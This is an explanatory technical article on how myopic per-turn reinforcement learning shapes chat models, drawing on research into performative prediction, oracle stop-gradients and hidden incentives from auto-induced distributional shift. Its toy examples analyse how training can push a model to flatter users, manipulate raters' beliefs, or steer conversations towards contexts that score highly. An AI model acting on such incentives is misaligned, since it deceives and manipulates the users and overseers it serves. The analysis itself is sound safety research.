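| Turn | Rating of a candid reply | Rating of an evasive reply | Contribution to the per-turn gradient |
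|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 2p(1 − p) |
| 2 | −2 | +2 | −4p(1 − p) |
| 3 | +100 if the second reply was candid, −100 if not | the same | 0 |

The user reaches the second turn whatever the model writes at the first. At the third turn, the rating depends only on what happened earlier, so the choice of reply there contributes nothing. The per-turn gradient is therefore

F_0(θ) = 2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p).

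This is negative for every finite θ, so training lowers p towards 0 and the model becomes evasive at every turn. The discounted return at γ = 0 is the first rating, 2p − 1, which falls to −1. The undiscounted return is 198p − 99, which falls to −99. Both are the worst values any policy could get.

Either proper objective would have led to the opposite result. At p = 0.5, the gradient of the γ = 0 objective is +0.5, because it trains only the first reply, where candour gets the higher rating. The full gradient is +49.5, because it credits the second reply with the large rating at turn 3. The per-turn gradient is −0.5. It updates the second reply, unlike the γ = 0 gradient, but leaves out that reply's consequences, which the full gradient includes.

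Myopia accounts for 196 of the 198 points between the best undiscounted return and the worst. If the model had a separate parameter for each turn, per-turn training would make it candid at the first turn and evasive at the second, for a return of 1 + 2 − 100 = −97. Sharing the parameter accounts for the other two points, because the incentive at the second turn overrides the weaker one at the first. Sharing also makes the outcome the worst possible by the γ = 0 standard, which myopia alone would not do.

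The update in this example is a gradient, so the damage must have another cause. With a single parameter, there are no cross-derivatives to compare, and any continuous update is the derivative of some function. Here −2p(1 − p) is the derivative of −2p with respect to the parameter, so per-turn training does climb an objective, but a perverse one. The two-decision counterexample shows that an objective need not exist, and the shared-parameter counterexample shows that the update can lead to a terrible policy.

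Language models share their parameters across all turns, and Nota and Thomas argue that such sharing is normal whenever a network represents the policy. But a language model also reads the whole conversation and can learn to behave differently at different turns, so it lies somewhere between the two extremes. The example also depends on a reward of 100 that arrives just beyond the horizon of the update. With a discount of γ per turn and the outer factor dropped, the update is

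F_γ(θ) = (200γ − 2) · p(1 − p),

which favours candour as soon as γ exceeds 0.01.

Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for discounts of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. In this example, with a discount of 0.99 per turn, the large rating would have to arrive about 460 turns after the second reply to produce the same failure. If the discount applies per token, a single long reply can create an equivalent delay.

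### How far is the update from the full gradient?

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, treats the update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return and measures the error. The starting point is that the return can be written in terms of the discounted values, with the weights from the lemma:

J(θ) = Σ_c d_γ(c) · V_γ(c), where d_γ(c) = d_1(c) + (1 − γ) · Σ_{t≥2} d_t(c).

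This holds for every γ. Changing γ only moves the influence of earlier replies between the two factors. At γ = 1, all of it is in V_γ, because only opening messages have any weight and their frequency doesn't depend on the model. At γ = 0, V_γ covers a single rating, so all the influence across turns is in d_γ. Differentiating with the product rule gives F_γ plus a term with ∇d_γ, and so

F_γ(θ) = ∇J(θ) − (1 − γ) · Σ_{t≥2} Σ_c V_γ(c) · ∇d_t(c).

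Nota then shows that the magnitude of the error term is at most (1 − γ) · L, where L is a constant that doesn't depend on γ, so the error goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

At γ = 0, the factor 1 − γ is 1 and the error is exactly the context term, so the bound shows only that the context term is no larger than some constant. In the original flattery example, the error is 0.075 · (1 − γ), which is 0.00075 at γ = 0.99 and 0.075 at γ = 0.

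The constant in the bound is too large to be informative about chat. It contains the largest possible return, a limit on how fast the state frequencies can change, and the number of states, which in a conversation is the number of transcripts that could occur. The bound's linear form can also be misleading for long conversations, since the discount on a rating compounds with every turn of delay.

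The bound lets Nota prove a convergence result for a trainer who raises γ during training. The step sizes must shrink at a standard rate, and 1 − γ must shrink at least in proportion to them. The gradient of the undiscounted return then goes to zero, as it would under ordinary gradient ascent. A policy with zero gradient may not be optimal, although the paper's conclusion describes the result as convergence to the optimal policy. The theorem also assumes a limit on the gradient of the log-probabilities that, as Nota concedes, standard neural networks rarely satisfy.

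Per-turn training can't meet the condition on γ because it keeps γ at zero throughout. The step sizes shrink while 1 − γ stays at 1, so the error remains as large as the context term however long training continues.

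## Where does per-turn training settle?

A training run settles when its expected update is zero. For per-turn training on the current model's own conversations, the condition is

Σ_t Σ_c d_t(c) · ∇v(c) = 0,

where v(c) is the expected rating of the model's reply in context c. The policies that meet this condition depend on whether the model can change its replies in one context without changing them in others.

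### Separate parameters for each context

Take a context c with its own parameter and two possible replies, A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The per-turn update to that parameter is

d_t(c) · p(1 − p) · (r_A − r_B).

As long as a context c comes up at all, d_t(c) is positive, so the sign of the update depends only on the two ratings. Training therefore makes the better-rated reply more common in every context and settles at the policy that gives the highest-rated reply everywhere. The context distribution affects only the speed, so a context that comes up in 1% of conversations needs ten times as many updates as one that comes up in 10%.

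Some contexts can become rarer during training, however. In the flattery example, per-turn training makes flattery rare, so the model gets less and less practice at replying to flattered users. With unlimited training this wouldn't matter, but in a real run the model may keep whatever habits it started with in those contexts.

The policy that per-turn training settles on can be poor over a whole conversation. With the user who reports a broken program, it settles on guessing. The loss in total rating can be much larger in longer conversations. Suppose ratings lie between 0 and 1, and a first reply rated 0.51 leads to nine ratings of 0, while one rated 0.50 leads to nine ratings of 1. Per-turn training then selects the first reply, for a total of 0.51 instead of 9.50.

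### Shared parameters

A language model uses the same parameters in every context, so a change that improves its replies in one context can make them worse in another. Training then settles at a compromise, and the context distribution determines how much each context counts.

For example, suppose a single parameter x between 0 and 1 sets how detailed the model's replies are, apart from slight random variation. At the first turn, annotators don't care about detail. By the second turn, some users are confused and need a detailed reply, so annotators rate the model's reply to them 1 − (1 − x)². The other users want a brief reply, so annotators rate the model's reply to them 1 − x². A more detailed first reply leaves fewer users confused, and the confused share is w(x) = 0.6 − 0.4x.

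The per-turn gradient takes w as given:

2w(1 − x) − 2(1 − w)x = 2(w − x).

Training therefore moves x towards the current share of confused users. If the trainer used stored conversations in which 60% of users were confused, x would settle at 0.6. With on-policy contexts, more detailed replies lower the confused share, so training settles where x = 0.6 − 0.4x, at about 0.43. No update credits the model for lowering that share.

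The full gradient adds the effect of x on w, multiplied by the difference between the ratings in the two kinds of context. This difference depends on how highly annotators rate confused users' conversations overall. Suppose they rate every reply to a confused user lower by an amount k:

| k | Where per-turn training settles | Where the return is highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
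| 2 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Per-turn training settles at the same point for every k, because k acts as a baseline. Preference comparisons can't determine k, so they are enough to find this point but not the policy with the highest return, which can depend on k.

A compromise can also be much worse than this. In Nota and Thomas's example with candid and evasive replies, training ended at the worst possible policy.

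### Stable and optimal points

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of models that influence their own data. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z.

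A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it causes, with those data taken as fixed:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)}[ ℓ(z; θ) ].

It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each model faces the data that it causes itself:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ)}[ ℓ(z; θ) ].

In per-turn training, z is a context, the loss is the negative expected rating −v(c), and D(θ) is the context distribution d_t averaged over turns. If the number of turns is fixed, the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. A stable policy gets the highest possible ratings in the contexts it brings about, but another policy might bring about better contexts.

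Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The coin has a label X, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, but the true probability is ½ + aX + sθX, so a fraction s of the prediction's deviation from ½ is added to the true probability. With squared-error loss, the stable point is θ = a/(1 − s) and the optimal one is θ = a/(1 − 2s).

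With a = s = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model predicts heads with 75% probability, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its predictions are further from the coin's actual probability, but they make the coin more predictable, which slightly lowers the average squared error, from 0.188 to 0.183.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of solution are close together under three assumptions:

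- **Sensitivity.** Changing the parameters by a distance δ changes the data distribution by at most s·δ. They measure this change by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction of the parameter space.
- **Limited dependence on the data.** The loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data point.

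Every stable point then lies within 2Ls/m of every optimal point.

Another of their theorems covers a developer who repeatedly collects data with the current model and retrains on that data until the loss is as low as possible. If the gradient of the loss also changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or the data, and s is less than m/β, this procedure converges to a unique stable point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most sβ/m. They prove a similar result, with a stricter limit on s, for taking a single gradient step per round, which is closer to per-turn training on fresh conversations.

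The example with detailed replies meets all these conditions. If y is 1 for a confused user and 0 for any other, the loss is (y − x)² + ky plus a constant, which gives m = β = 2 and s = 0.4. Starting from x = 0 and retraining fully each time, the model moves to 0.6, 0.36, 0.456 and 0.418, and converges to 0.43. For k = 0.5, L is 1.5 and the theorem allows the stable and optimal points to be up to 0.6 apart. The actual distance is 0.07. Since x can only lie between 0 and 1, the bound is very loose here.

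### Which assumptions fail for language models?

Strong convexity is the assumption that most clearly fails. A neural network's loss has many separate minima, since reordering its internal units gives different parameters but exactly the same replies. Even the flattery example, which has only one parameter, violates the assumption, because the rating flattens out as θ1 moves towards either extreme and no finite value is best. The distance theorem therefore doesn't apply. In the flattery example, per-turn training drives flattery towards 0%, while the return is highest at 100%.

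The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model partly makes up for this. In the flattery example, suppose the starting model flatters half the time and we subtract 0.025·θ1² from the objective. Per-turn training then settles at 38% flattery, and training on the return settles at 70%. The penalty pulls both results towards the starting model and therefore towards each other. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar quadratic penalty for losses that are convex but not strongly convex.

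The sensitivity assumption is more plausible, because contexts can't change abruptly when replies change only slightly. If a change in the policy alters the distribution of replies in any context by at most α in total variation, the distribution of contexts at turn t changes by at most (t − 1)α. But this bound grows with the length of the conversation, and the theorem is stated in terms of changes in parameters, where a small change may have a large effect on the replies.

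The theory also requires a model to produce the same data distribution whenever the developer deploys it. This assumption fails if people learn from earlier conversations, for example to expect flattery or to include their code, because the context distribution then depends on which models they used before.

Perdomo and colleagues show that full retraining can fail to converge if strong convexity, smoothness or the limit on s is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates forever between predicting 0 and 1, and no stable point exists.

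For a language model, one can usually say only that a run has reached a policy with a zero per-turn gradient. Very small changes in the parameters would then not raise the ratings on the model's own contexts, but a large change still might.

### Differentiating inside or outside the average

Two gradients that look almost identical lead to different solutions, one to the stable solution and the other to the optimal one. Treutlein and Hudson explain the difference in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. They consider an oracle, an AI system that only makes predictions, whose predictions can influence what they are about. The oracle announces a probability p that an event will happen, and the event then happens with probability f(p). The oracle gets a score S(p, y), where y is the outcome. They assume a strictly proper scoring rule, so if the announcement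 had no influence, only the true probability would earn the best expected score.

A trainer can average the gradients of the scores for the outcomes that occurred, or take the gradient of the average score:

- inside the average: E_{y∼f(p)}[ ∇S(p, y) ]
- outside the average: ∇E_{y∼f(p)}[ S(p, y) ]

The inside gradient treats the outcome as given, which is the same as putting a stop-gradient on f(p). It is zero where f(p) = p, meaning the announced prediction is accurate once people have reacted to it. Treutlein and Hudson call this a fixed point and prove that fixed points are exactly the performatively stable predictions. The outside gradient also includes the announcement's effect on the event, so following it leads towards performatively optimal predictions.

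Suppose an oracle predicts whether a bank will fail, and its announcement makes depositors withdraw their money. Let f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p and let the score be −(y − p)². The inside gradient is

2(f(p) − p) = 0.8 − 1.2p,

which is zero at p = 2/3. The bank then fails with probability 2/3, as announced. The outside gradient adds f′(p)(2p − 1) = 0.8p − 0.4, so it equals 0.4 − 0.4p and keeps pushing until p = 1. The oracle then announces certain failure and the bank fails with probability 0.8. The expected score rises from −0.22 to −0.20 because the outcome has become easier to predict, but the announcement is wrong and the bank is in more danger.

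*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023), the published version of this work, shows that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. For any fixed point other than complete certainty, one can construct a response f whose only fixed point is that one, but under which a different announcement scores higher.

The two updates for a conversation differ in the same way. The per-turn gradient is Σ_t E_{c∼d_t}[ ∇v(c) ], with ∇ inside the average over contexts, and the full gradient is Σ_t ∇E_{c∼d_t}[ v(c) ], with ∇ outside it.

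But this describes only how per-turn training treats contexts. Within a turn, REINFORCE differentiates the average rating, including any effect of the reply on that rating. If a chat model announces the bank's chance of failure and the trainer multiplies the log-probability gradient by −(y − p)² after the outcome is known, the model learns to announce certain failure, even if no later turn gets credit. Treutlein and Hudson note that policy gradients on the expected score again push toward optimal predictions. They point to decoupled approval, which samples the action and the query for approval independently, as a way to keep the stop-gradient in a policy-gradient method.

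### Why prefer stable points?

Treutlein and Hudson think it is safest for oracles to predict only things they cannot influence. Among oracles that can influence the world, they prefer those with a stop-gradient for two reasons. Such an oracle reports its true beliefs, which gives people better information for their decisions. It also doesn't optimise its choice among fixed points, so it has less reason to steer the world towards whatever outcome scores best.

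Their second reason carries over to chat models better than their first. Per-turn training gives the model no credit for steering users towards contexts with high ratings, unless some outer selection process restores that credit, which the next section discusses. But a stable chat policy isn't necessarily honest. A fixed point of a forecast is accurate by definition, whereas a stable chat policy only gives the replies that annotators rate highest in the contexts it produces. If they rated flattery above plain replies, the stable policy would flatter. The lack of credit for steering also removes the incentive to ask for the missing code, so some of the unrewarded influence is useful.

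Treutlein and Hudson also warn that nothing in the procedure selects a good fixed point. The endpoint depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure. They prove that, under some smoothness conditions, small gradient steps converge from nearby starting points when f′(p) is less than 1 at the fixed point. Full retraining converges only if f′(p) is between −1 and 1, so it can oscillate around a fixed point that small steps would reach. If f′(p) is greater than 1, even small steps move away from the fixed point.

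The example with detailed replies can show how the starting point matters. Suppose detailed replies now lead users to ask more complicated questions, which in turn need detailed replies. Let the share of complicated second questions be

w(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

The per-turn update is still 2(w(x) − x), which is zero at x = 0, ½ and 1. The middle point is unstable because w has a slope of 2 there, so a model that starts at 0.45 becomes as brief as possible and one that starts at 0.55 becomes as detailed as possible. If annotators rate every reply to a complicated question 0.5 lower, the brief model scores 1 at the second turn and the detailed model scores 0.5. Per-turn training still cannot move a model from the detailed policy to the brief one, because both are stable.

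### When the environment's rules depend on the policy

Debmalya Mandal and two co-authors introduced performative reinforcement learning in 2023, extending the theory of Perdomo and colleagues to sequences of decisions. Deploying a policy changes the transition probabilities and rewards of the decision problem. A policy is stable if it earns the highest return when the transition probabilities and rewards it brings about are held fixed.

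In the model of conversation used so far, the user's rule T and the reward r don't depend on θ, and training changes only which contexts come up. Every policy therefore faces the same problem, so a stable policy in the reinforcement-learning sense is the one with the highest return. The return counts later rewards toward earlier actions, which per-turn training doesn't do.

| | What the learner takes as fixed | Credit for later rewards |
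|---|---|---|
| Per-turn training | How often each context comes up | None |
| Stable policy in performative reinforcement learning | How the environment responds and what it rewards | Full, apart from any discount |
| Optimal policy in performative reinforcement learning | Nothing that the policy affects | Full, apart from any discount |

The theory applies to chat if users change their habits in response to a deployed model. If people who have talked to a flattering model become impatient with plain answers, T depends on the policy. Even the full gradient would then leave out part of the model's influence, because the gradient is derived with T held constant.

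In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) build on an earlier proof that a stable policy in this setting can remain a constant distance from the optimal one. They add that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality. An optimal policy must be stationary, meaning that the gradient of the true objective gives no direction of improvement.

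Their own algorithm estimates that gradient by changing the policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, deploying both versions, and comparing the return of each in the environment it produces. They call it the first algorithm to reach an optimal policy in a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. Halving the permitted error takes 16 times as many evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor.

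The guarantee depends on three strong conditions. The environment must change smoothly with the policy, every state must occur with at least some minimum frequency, and a bonus for random behaviour must be large relative to the environment's response. The optimum is therefore the best policy for a return that includes this bonus. A chat model can't meet the second condition in any useful way because most possible transcripts will never occur. The method would also require a developer to try many versions of the model on users to measure how each one changes their behaviour. Chen and Huang tested it only in a simulated environment, where it outperformed repeated retraining.

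Other work keeps stability as the goal but weakens the assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) lets the developer choose a model at random from a mixture each time. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1, switching at random between a prediction of ½ and one just below it is almost stable, because half the outcomes are then 1 and no single prediction does noticeably better on them. Such mixtures exist even when the data change abruptly with the model, whereas a single stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find. For certain problems, stable mixtures are also optimal. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that, under the earlier assumptions about curvature and sensitivity, one can turn a stable mixture into a single stable model.

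Mixtures solve the problem less completely when decisions come in sequence. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) distinguishes global from local stability. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more, on average, in the environments the mixture causes. It is locally stable if no other policy improves on it when changes in behaviour at each state are weighted by how often the mixture's own policies reach that state. Mandal shows that a single policy is locally stable exactly when it has no first-order improvement, and that a simple algorithm reaches local stability in any environment, however abruptly it responds.

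Mandal's counterexample is a chain of H steps with two actions. In one version, the first action is always safe and the second ends the run with probability 2ε. In the other, the roles are reversed. The environment always uses the version in which the deployed policy does worse. Suppose H is 10, ε is 0.1, and the mixture contains two policies that choose almost evenly between the actions, one leaning slightly each way. Each version then occurs half the time, and a run survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

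Changing the choice at a single step gains nothing, because a step that is safer in one version is riskier by the same amount in the other. But a policy that always takes the first action is certain to survive in one version and has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) in the other, for an average of about 55%. The mixture is therefore locally but not globally stable, and Mandal proves that no mixture is globally stable in this environment.

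With only one step, both options survive 90% of the time and the two kinds of stability are the same. In longer chains, guarantees of global stability require a limit on how far the policy can change the transition probabilities. Even then, Mandal's bound leaves a gap proportional to that limit. Mandal calls the gap unavoidable, but the supporting theorem covers only learners that see a limited number of runs.

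## When can training on immediate rewards still favour influence over later turns?

Per-turn training gives a reply no credit for steering the user towards contexts that earn high ratings, as long as the trainer uses the policy gradient and multiplies it by the reply's own rating. A reply can still get credit for later turns if the trainer uses another learning algorithm, selects among trained models or chooses a faulty baseline, or if its rating already includes that credit.

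Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how this happens in small artificial environments. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's input data caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is "present" if the shift would raise the system's score. It is "hidden" if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would. They looked for changes to the training method that reveal a hidden incentive without changing the reward.

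### A game against one's past self

In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent repeats the agent's move from the previous round. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more in either row, but an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −1/2. The agent doesn't observe its previous move, and a single parameter sets its probability of defecting. With γ = 0, a learner passes the test if it learns to defect. The flattery example has the same payoff structure, with a loss of 0.1 now and a gain of 0.3 later.

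REINFORCE with γ = 0 passed almost every time. The previous move adds 1 or 0 to the reward, and the agent samples its current move independently of the previous one. That part of the reward therefore acts as a baseline, and its product with the log-probability gradient averages to zero. Only the 1/2 that the agent loses by cooperating affects the expected gradient.

### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperated

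Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. At γ = 0, the value is the expected immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues estimated it by averaging all the rewards each move had earned so far, and the agent explored at random in 10% of rounds. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating in 80–90% of rounds. In a larger set of 30 that included these five, ten failed by continuing to cooperate. The cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

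The averages mix the two rows of the table because the agent can't tell which row it is in. If both rows were equally common for each move, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent's preferred move usually stays the same for many rounds, so cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0. If the estimate for defecting rises above the estimate for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. It then earns +1/2 once and −1/2 in each later round, until the estimate for defecting falls back below the one for cooperating.

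In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. Given the reward table, this means about 7% of cooperative moves followed a defection and about 43% of defections followed a cooperative move. Switches in the two directions must be equally common over a long run, so the cooperation rate should be 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.07), or 86%, which agrees with the observed rate.

The failure needed a special starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an invented memory of defecting after a defection, which set its initial estimate for defecting at −1/2, and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Without such a set-up, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but not that the failure is common.

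### Is a chat model exposed to this?

If the agent in the game could observe its previous move, Q-learning would estimate the value of its actions separately for each previous move and prefer to defect in both cases. The same applies within a conversation, because a chat model reads its own earlier replies unless the trainer cuts off the early part of the transcript.

A transcript doesn't record everything about the user that earlier replies can affect, such as their mood or trust in the model. The model writes its next reply from the transcript alone, so among users with the same transcript, a single version of the model is no more likely to flatter those in a good mood than the others. The user's mood therefore doesn't bias the policy gradient's estimate of the reply's effect.

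The problem can return when a developer pools ratings from several versions of a model. Suppose users who are accustomed to a flattering assistant rate every reply 0.3 higher, perhaps because they have come to like it over many conversations. They rate flattery 0.8 and a plain reply 0.9, while other users rate them 0.5 and 0.6. Version A flatters 90% of the time and all its users are accustomed to flattery, while version B flatters 10% of the time and none of its users are. With equal numbers of ratings from both versions, the averages are

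- flattery: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77
- plain replies: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63.

Every user rates flattery 0.1 lower than plain replies, but its pooled average is 0.14 higher. If a developer fitted a reward model to these ratings without the users' history, the model would score flattery higher, and per-turn training against it would make flattery more common. The usual preference data avoid this problem because the same person compares two replies to the same context, but separate thumbs-up ratings from users of different versions don't. This is an inference from the mechanism in the game, not a result from a chat model.

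### Selection in an outer loop

Population-based training (PBT) trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the worst 20% of learners receive the parameters and settings of learners from the top 20%, and the settings then change slightly at random. Gradient training is the inner loop, and this selection is the outer loop.

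Adding population-based training (PBT) to REINFORCE with γ = 0 often brought cooperation back, even though the reward was unchanged. PBT judged each learner only by its reward in the last round before copying. But that reward includes the benefit of having cooperated in the round before, so PBT tends to copy cooperators. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent copying, in tests with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

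Cooperation returned even when PBT copied after every round. To explain this, Krueger and colleagues describe five learners that change only by copying. All five cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defecting and earns +1/2. PBT then copies the defector over a second learner. In the next round the new defector earns +1/2, because its previous move was cooperative, but the original one earns −1/2. If we continue the example with the reward table, both defectors earn −1/2 in the third round, while the other three still earn 0. PBT then starts to replace the defectors, and all five cooperate again after the fifth round.

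They therefore distinguish two mechanisms. An outer loop can add up rewards over several rounds, or it can exploit the correlation between a learner's current policy and the state its earlier moves produced. To isolate the first mechanism, they replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

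A supervised-learning test gave similar results. The learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so predicting 0 for both is best. But if its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying in the next step and becomes easier to predict. The learner didn't exploit this under ordinary training, but it often did under PBT with a large population.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased the user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked their recommendations became more likely to return. Every ten steps, PBT replaced less accurate recommenders with copies of more accurate ones. Accuracy rose faster with PBT, but the mix of users and their interests also shifted faster. PBT increased this shift only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced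 it for less accurate ones. The feedback was built into the simulation, so the results show that selection can amplify it, but not how strong it is on a real platform.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner benefits from its earlier behaviour. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests, although some combinations of a small population and frequent copying still produced cooperation in up to 20% of rounds. It had no clear effect on the shift in the news simulation. They think it is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment drift apart and need different recommendations.

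No replication of these experiments appears to have been published. PBT is still in use. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) reports that population-based methods can improve performance significantly even without tuning any settings, which suggests that copying parameters has a substantial effect on its own.

### Choosing a model by its conversation scores

A developer who trains several versions of a chat model and releases the one with the best conversation scores is also running an outer loop. In the flattery example, suppose a round of per-turn training starts from a model that flatters 50% of the time. Because of random differences between runs, it produces five versions with flattery rates of 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%. Their expected returns, 1.2 + 0.2p, range from 1.27 to 1.31. The developer picks the version that flatters most, although the average gradient step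 in every run discouraged flattery. If this happens in every round, flattery keeps increasing.

If the developer had instead scored each version's replies to the same stored contexts, the version that flatters 35% of the time would have won, because flattery would have lowered a version's ratings without improving its second turn.

Selection of this kind is usually weak. If chance moves the second rating up or down by 0.5, a developer needs about 5,000 conversations per version before the random error in a comparison is as small as the 0.01 difference between neighbouring versions. Differences in general ability would often affect the choice more. A single choice is also limited to the range of behaviour that training happened to produce. PBT is stronger because it keeps training the versions it selects and repeats the selection many times.

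Tuning settings can have a larger effect than picking a version, because the settings may include the discount factor γ. In the flattery example, training rewards flattery when γ per turn exceeds 1/3. A developer who tries several values of γ and keeps the one with the highest conversation return will choose a value above 1/3, and training will no longer be myopic. Treutlein and Hudson make a similar point about oracles, that a search over learning algorithms that scores each one by its accumulated loss would favour algorithms that optimise the effect of their own predictions, even if the developer had started with a stop-gradient.

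Successive releases can also act as an outer loop. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection among an agent's deployed copies or successive versions, which favours the behaviour that maximises long-run growth. But it assumes that the agents' behaviour doesn't affect the situations they face, so it supports the comparison with an outer loop only for selection, not for influence over later contexts.

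The equivalent of context swapping in chat would be to test each version on conversations whose earlier replies came from the other versions, so that a version would gain nothing at turn 2 from its own flattery at turn 1. However, the developer would no longer measure how well a version continues its own conversations, which is usually the reason for testing whole conversations.

### A baseline that contains later ratings

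A trainer might use each conversation's average rating as the baseline, so that easy and difficult users count equally. The update for earlier replies then includes later ratings, with a negative sign.

Let the conversation have a fixed number of turns H, and let m be the average of its ratings. The multiplier for reply t is then

r_t − m = (1 − 1/H) · r_t − (1/H) · (the sum of all the other ratings).

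The earlier ratings average to zero when multiplied by g_t, but the later ones don't. Adding up over all turns, the expected update is

(1 − 1/H) · (per-turn gradient) − (1/H) · (context term).

In the flattery example, H is 2, the per-turn gradient is −0.025 and the context term is +0.075, so the update is −0.0125 − 0.0375 = −0.05. The individual ratings give the same result. A conversation that starts with flattery has an average rating of 0.7, so flattery's multiplier is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, while a plain reply's is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. At p = 0.5, g_1 is +0.5 for flattery, which occurs half the time, so the average update is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.05.

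The trainer intends an update of −0.025 but gets −0.05, while the full gradient is +0.05. These values are derived from the formulas, not measured in a training run.

Here the error discourages flattery, but it would also discourage useful replies that improve the rest of the conversation. Suppose one opening reply earns 0.65 and leads to a second rating of 0.9, while another earns 0.60 and leads to a second rating of 0.60. The first reply is better immediately and later, but its multiplier is 0.65 − 0.775 = −0.125, while the other's is 0. Training therefore makes the better reply rarer. In general, this baseline credits influence over later turns in the wrong direction, because lower later ratings raise a reply's multiplier.

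Longer conversations can make the error larger. If flattery raises every later rating by 0.3, the difference in credit between flattery and a plain reply in a conversation of H turns is −0.4 · (1 − 1/H). That is −0.2 for two turns and −0.36 for ten, while the per-turn difference is −0.1.

This baseline breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the reply, because the later ratings it uses depend on the reply through the user's response. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out the rule for single replies, and *SeeUPO* (2026), a method for training agents over several turns, applies it at each step.

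When a group's samples are separate, subtracting the group's mean only makes the average update slightly smaller. Averaging over the turns of a conversation is different because later turns depend on the earlier reply.

Subtracting the mean rating of a large mixed batch causes the same error on a much smaller scale. The B ratings in that mean include those of later turns in the same conversations, so the update contains −1/B times the context term, which is a thousandth of its size for a batch of 1,000 replies. A trainer can avoid even this error by subtracting the average of only the earlier ratings in the conversation, since the context already determines them. That average must exclude the current rating, because otherwise the first reply's multiplier is r_1 − r_1 = 0 and it never gets an update.

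Han and Hu also describe a bias that can occur even with a valid baseline. If a trainer clips the probability ratios, the corrected log-probability gradients no longer average to zero, so adding a constant to the rewards changes the average update. This bias can distort per-turn training, but it doesn't give credit for later turns unless the rewards or the baseline already contain later ratings.

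### Influencing the rater within the same turn

Per-turn training leaves out only the effects that come after the rating. If a reply persuades or flatters the person about to rate it, that effect is part of r_t, and REINFORCE gives the reply full credit for it. A persuaded user may stay persuaded, so training on immediate ratings can favour replies that change later turns, even though the update gives no credit for those changes.

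Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse decision problems in which an AI system's actions can change a person's preferences. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he rates −100 at first but +100 once he believes in them. If Bob rates each step with the preferences he has at that moment, influencing him increases total reward only from the third step onwards, so a system with a horizon of one step won't do it. If he rates each step after it has changed him, influencing him is optimal even with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this second case, because annotators judge replies after reading them, and the model may learn to win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

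In another of their examples, clickbait earns a high reward immediately but makes users lose trust in later recommendations. A system with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Flattery has the opposite pattern, reducing reward now and increasing it later. Myopic training therefore removes the incentive for some kinds of influence, but it can also hide the long-term harm of others.

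### Decoupled approval

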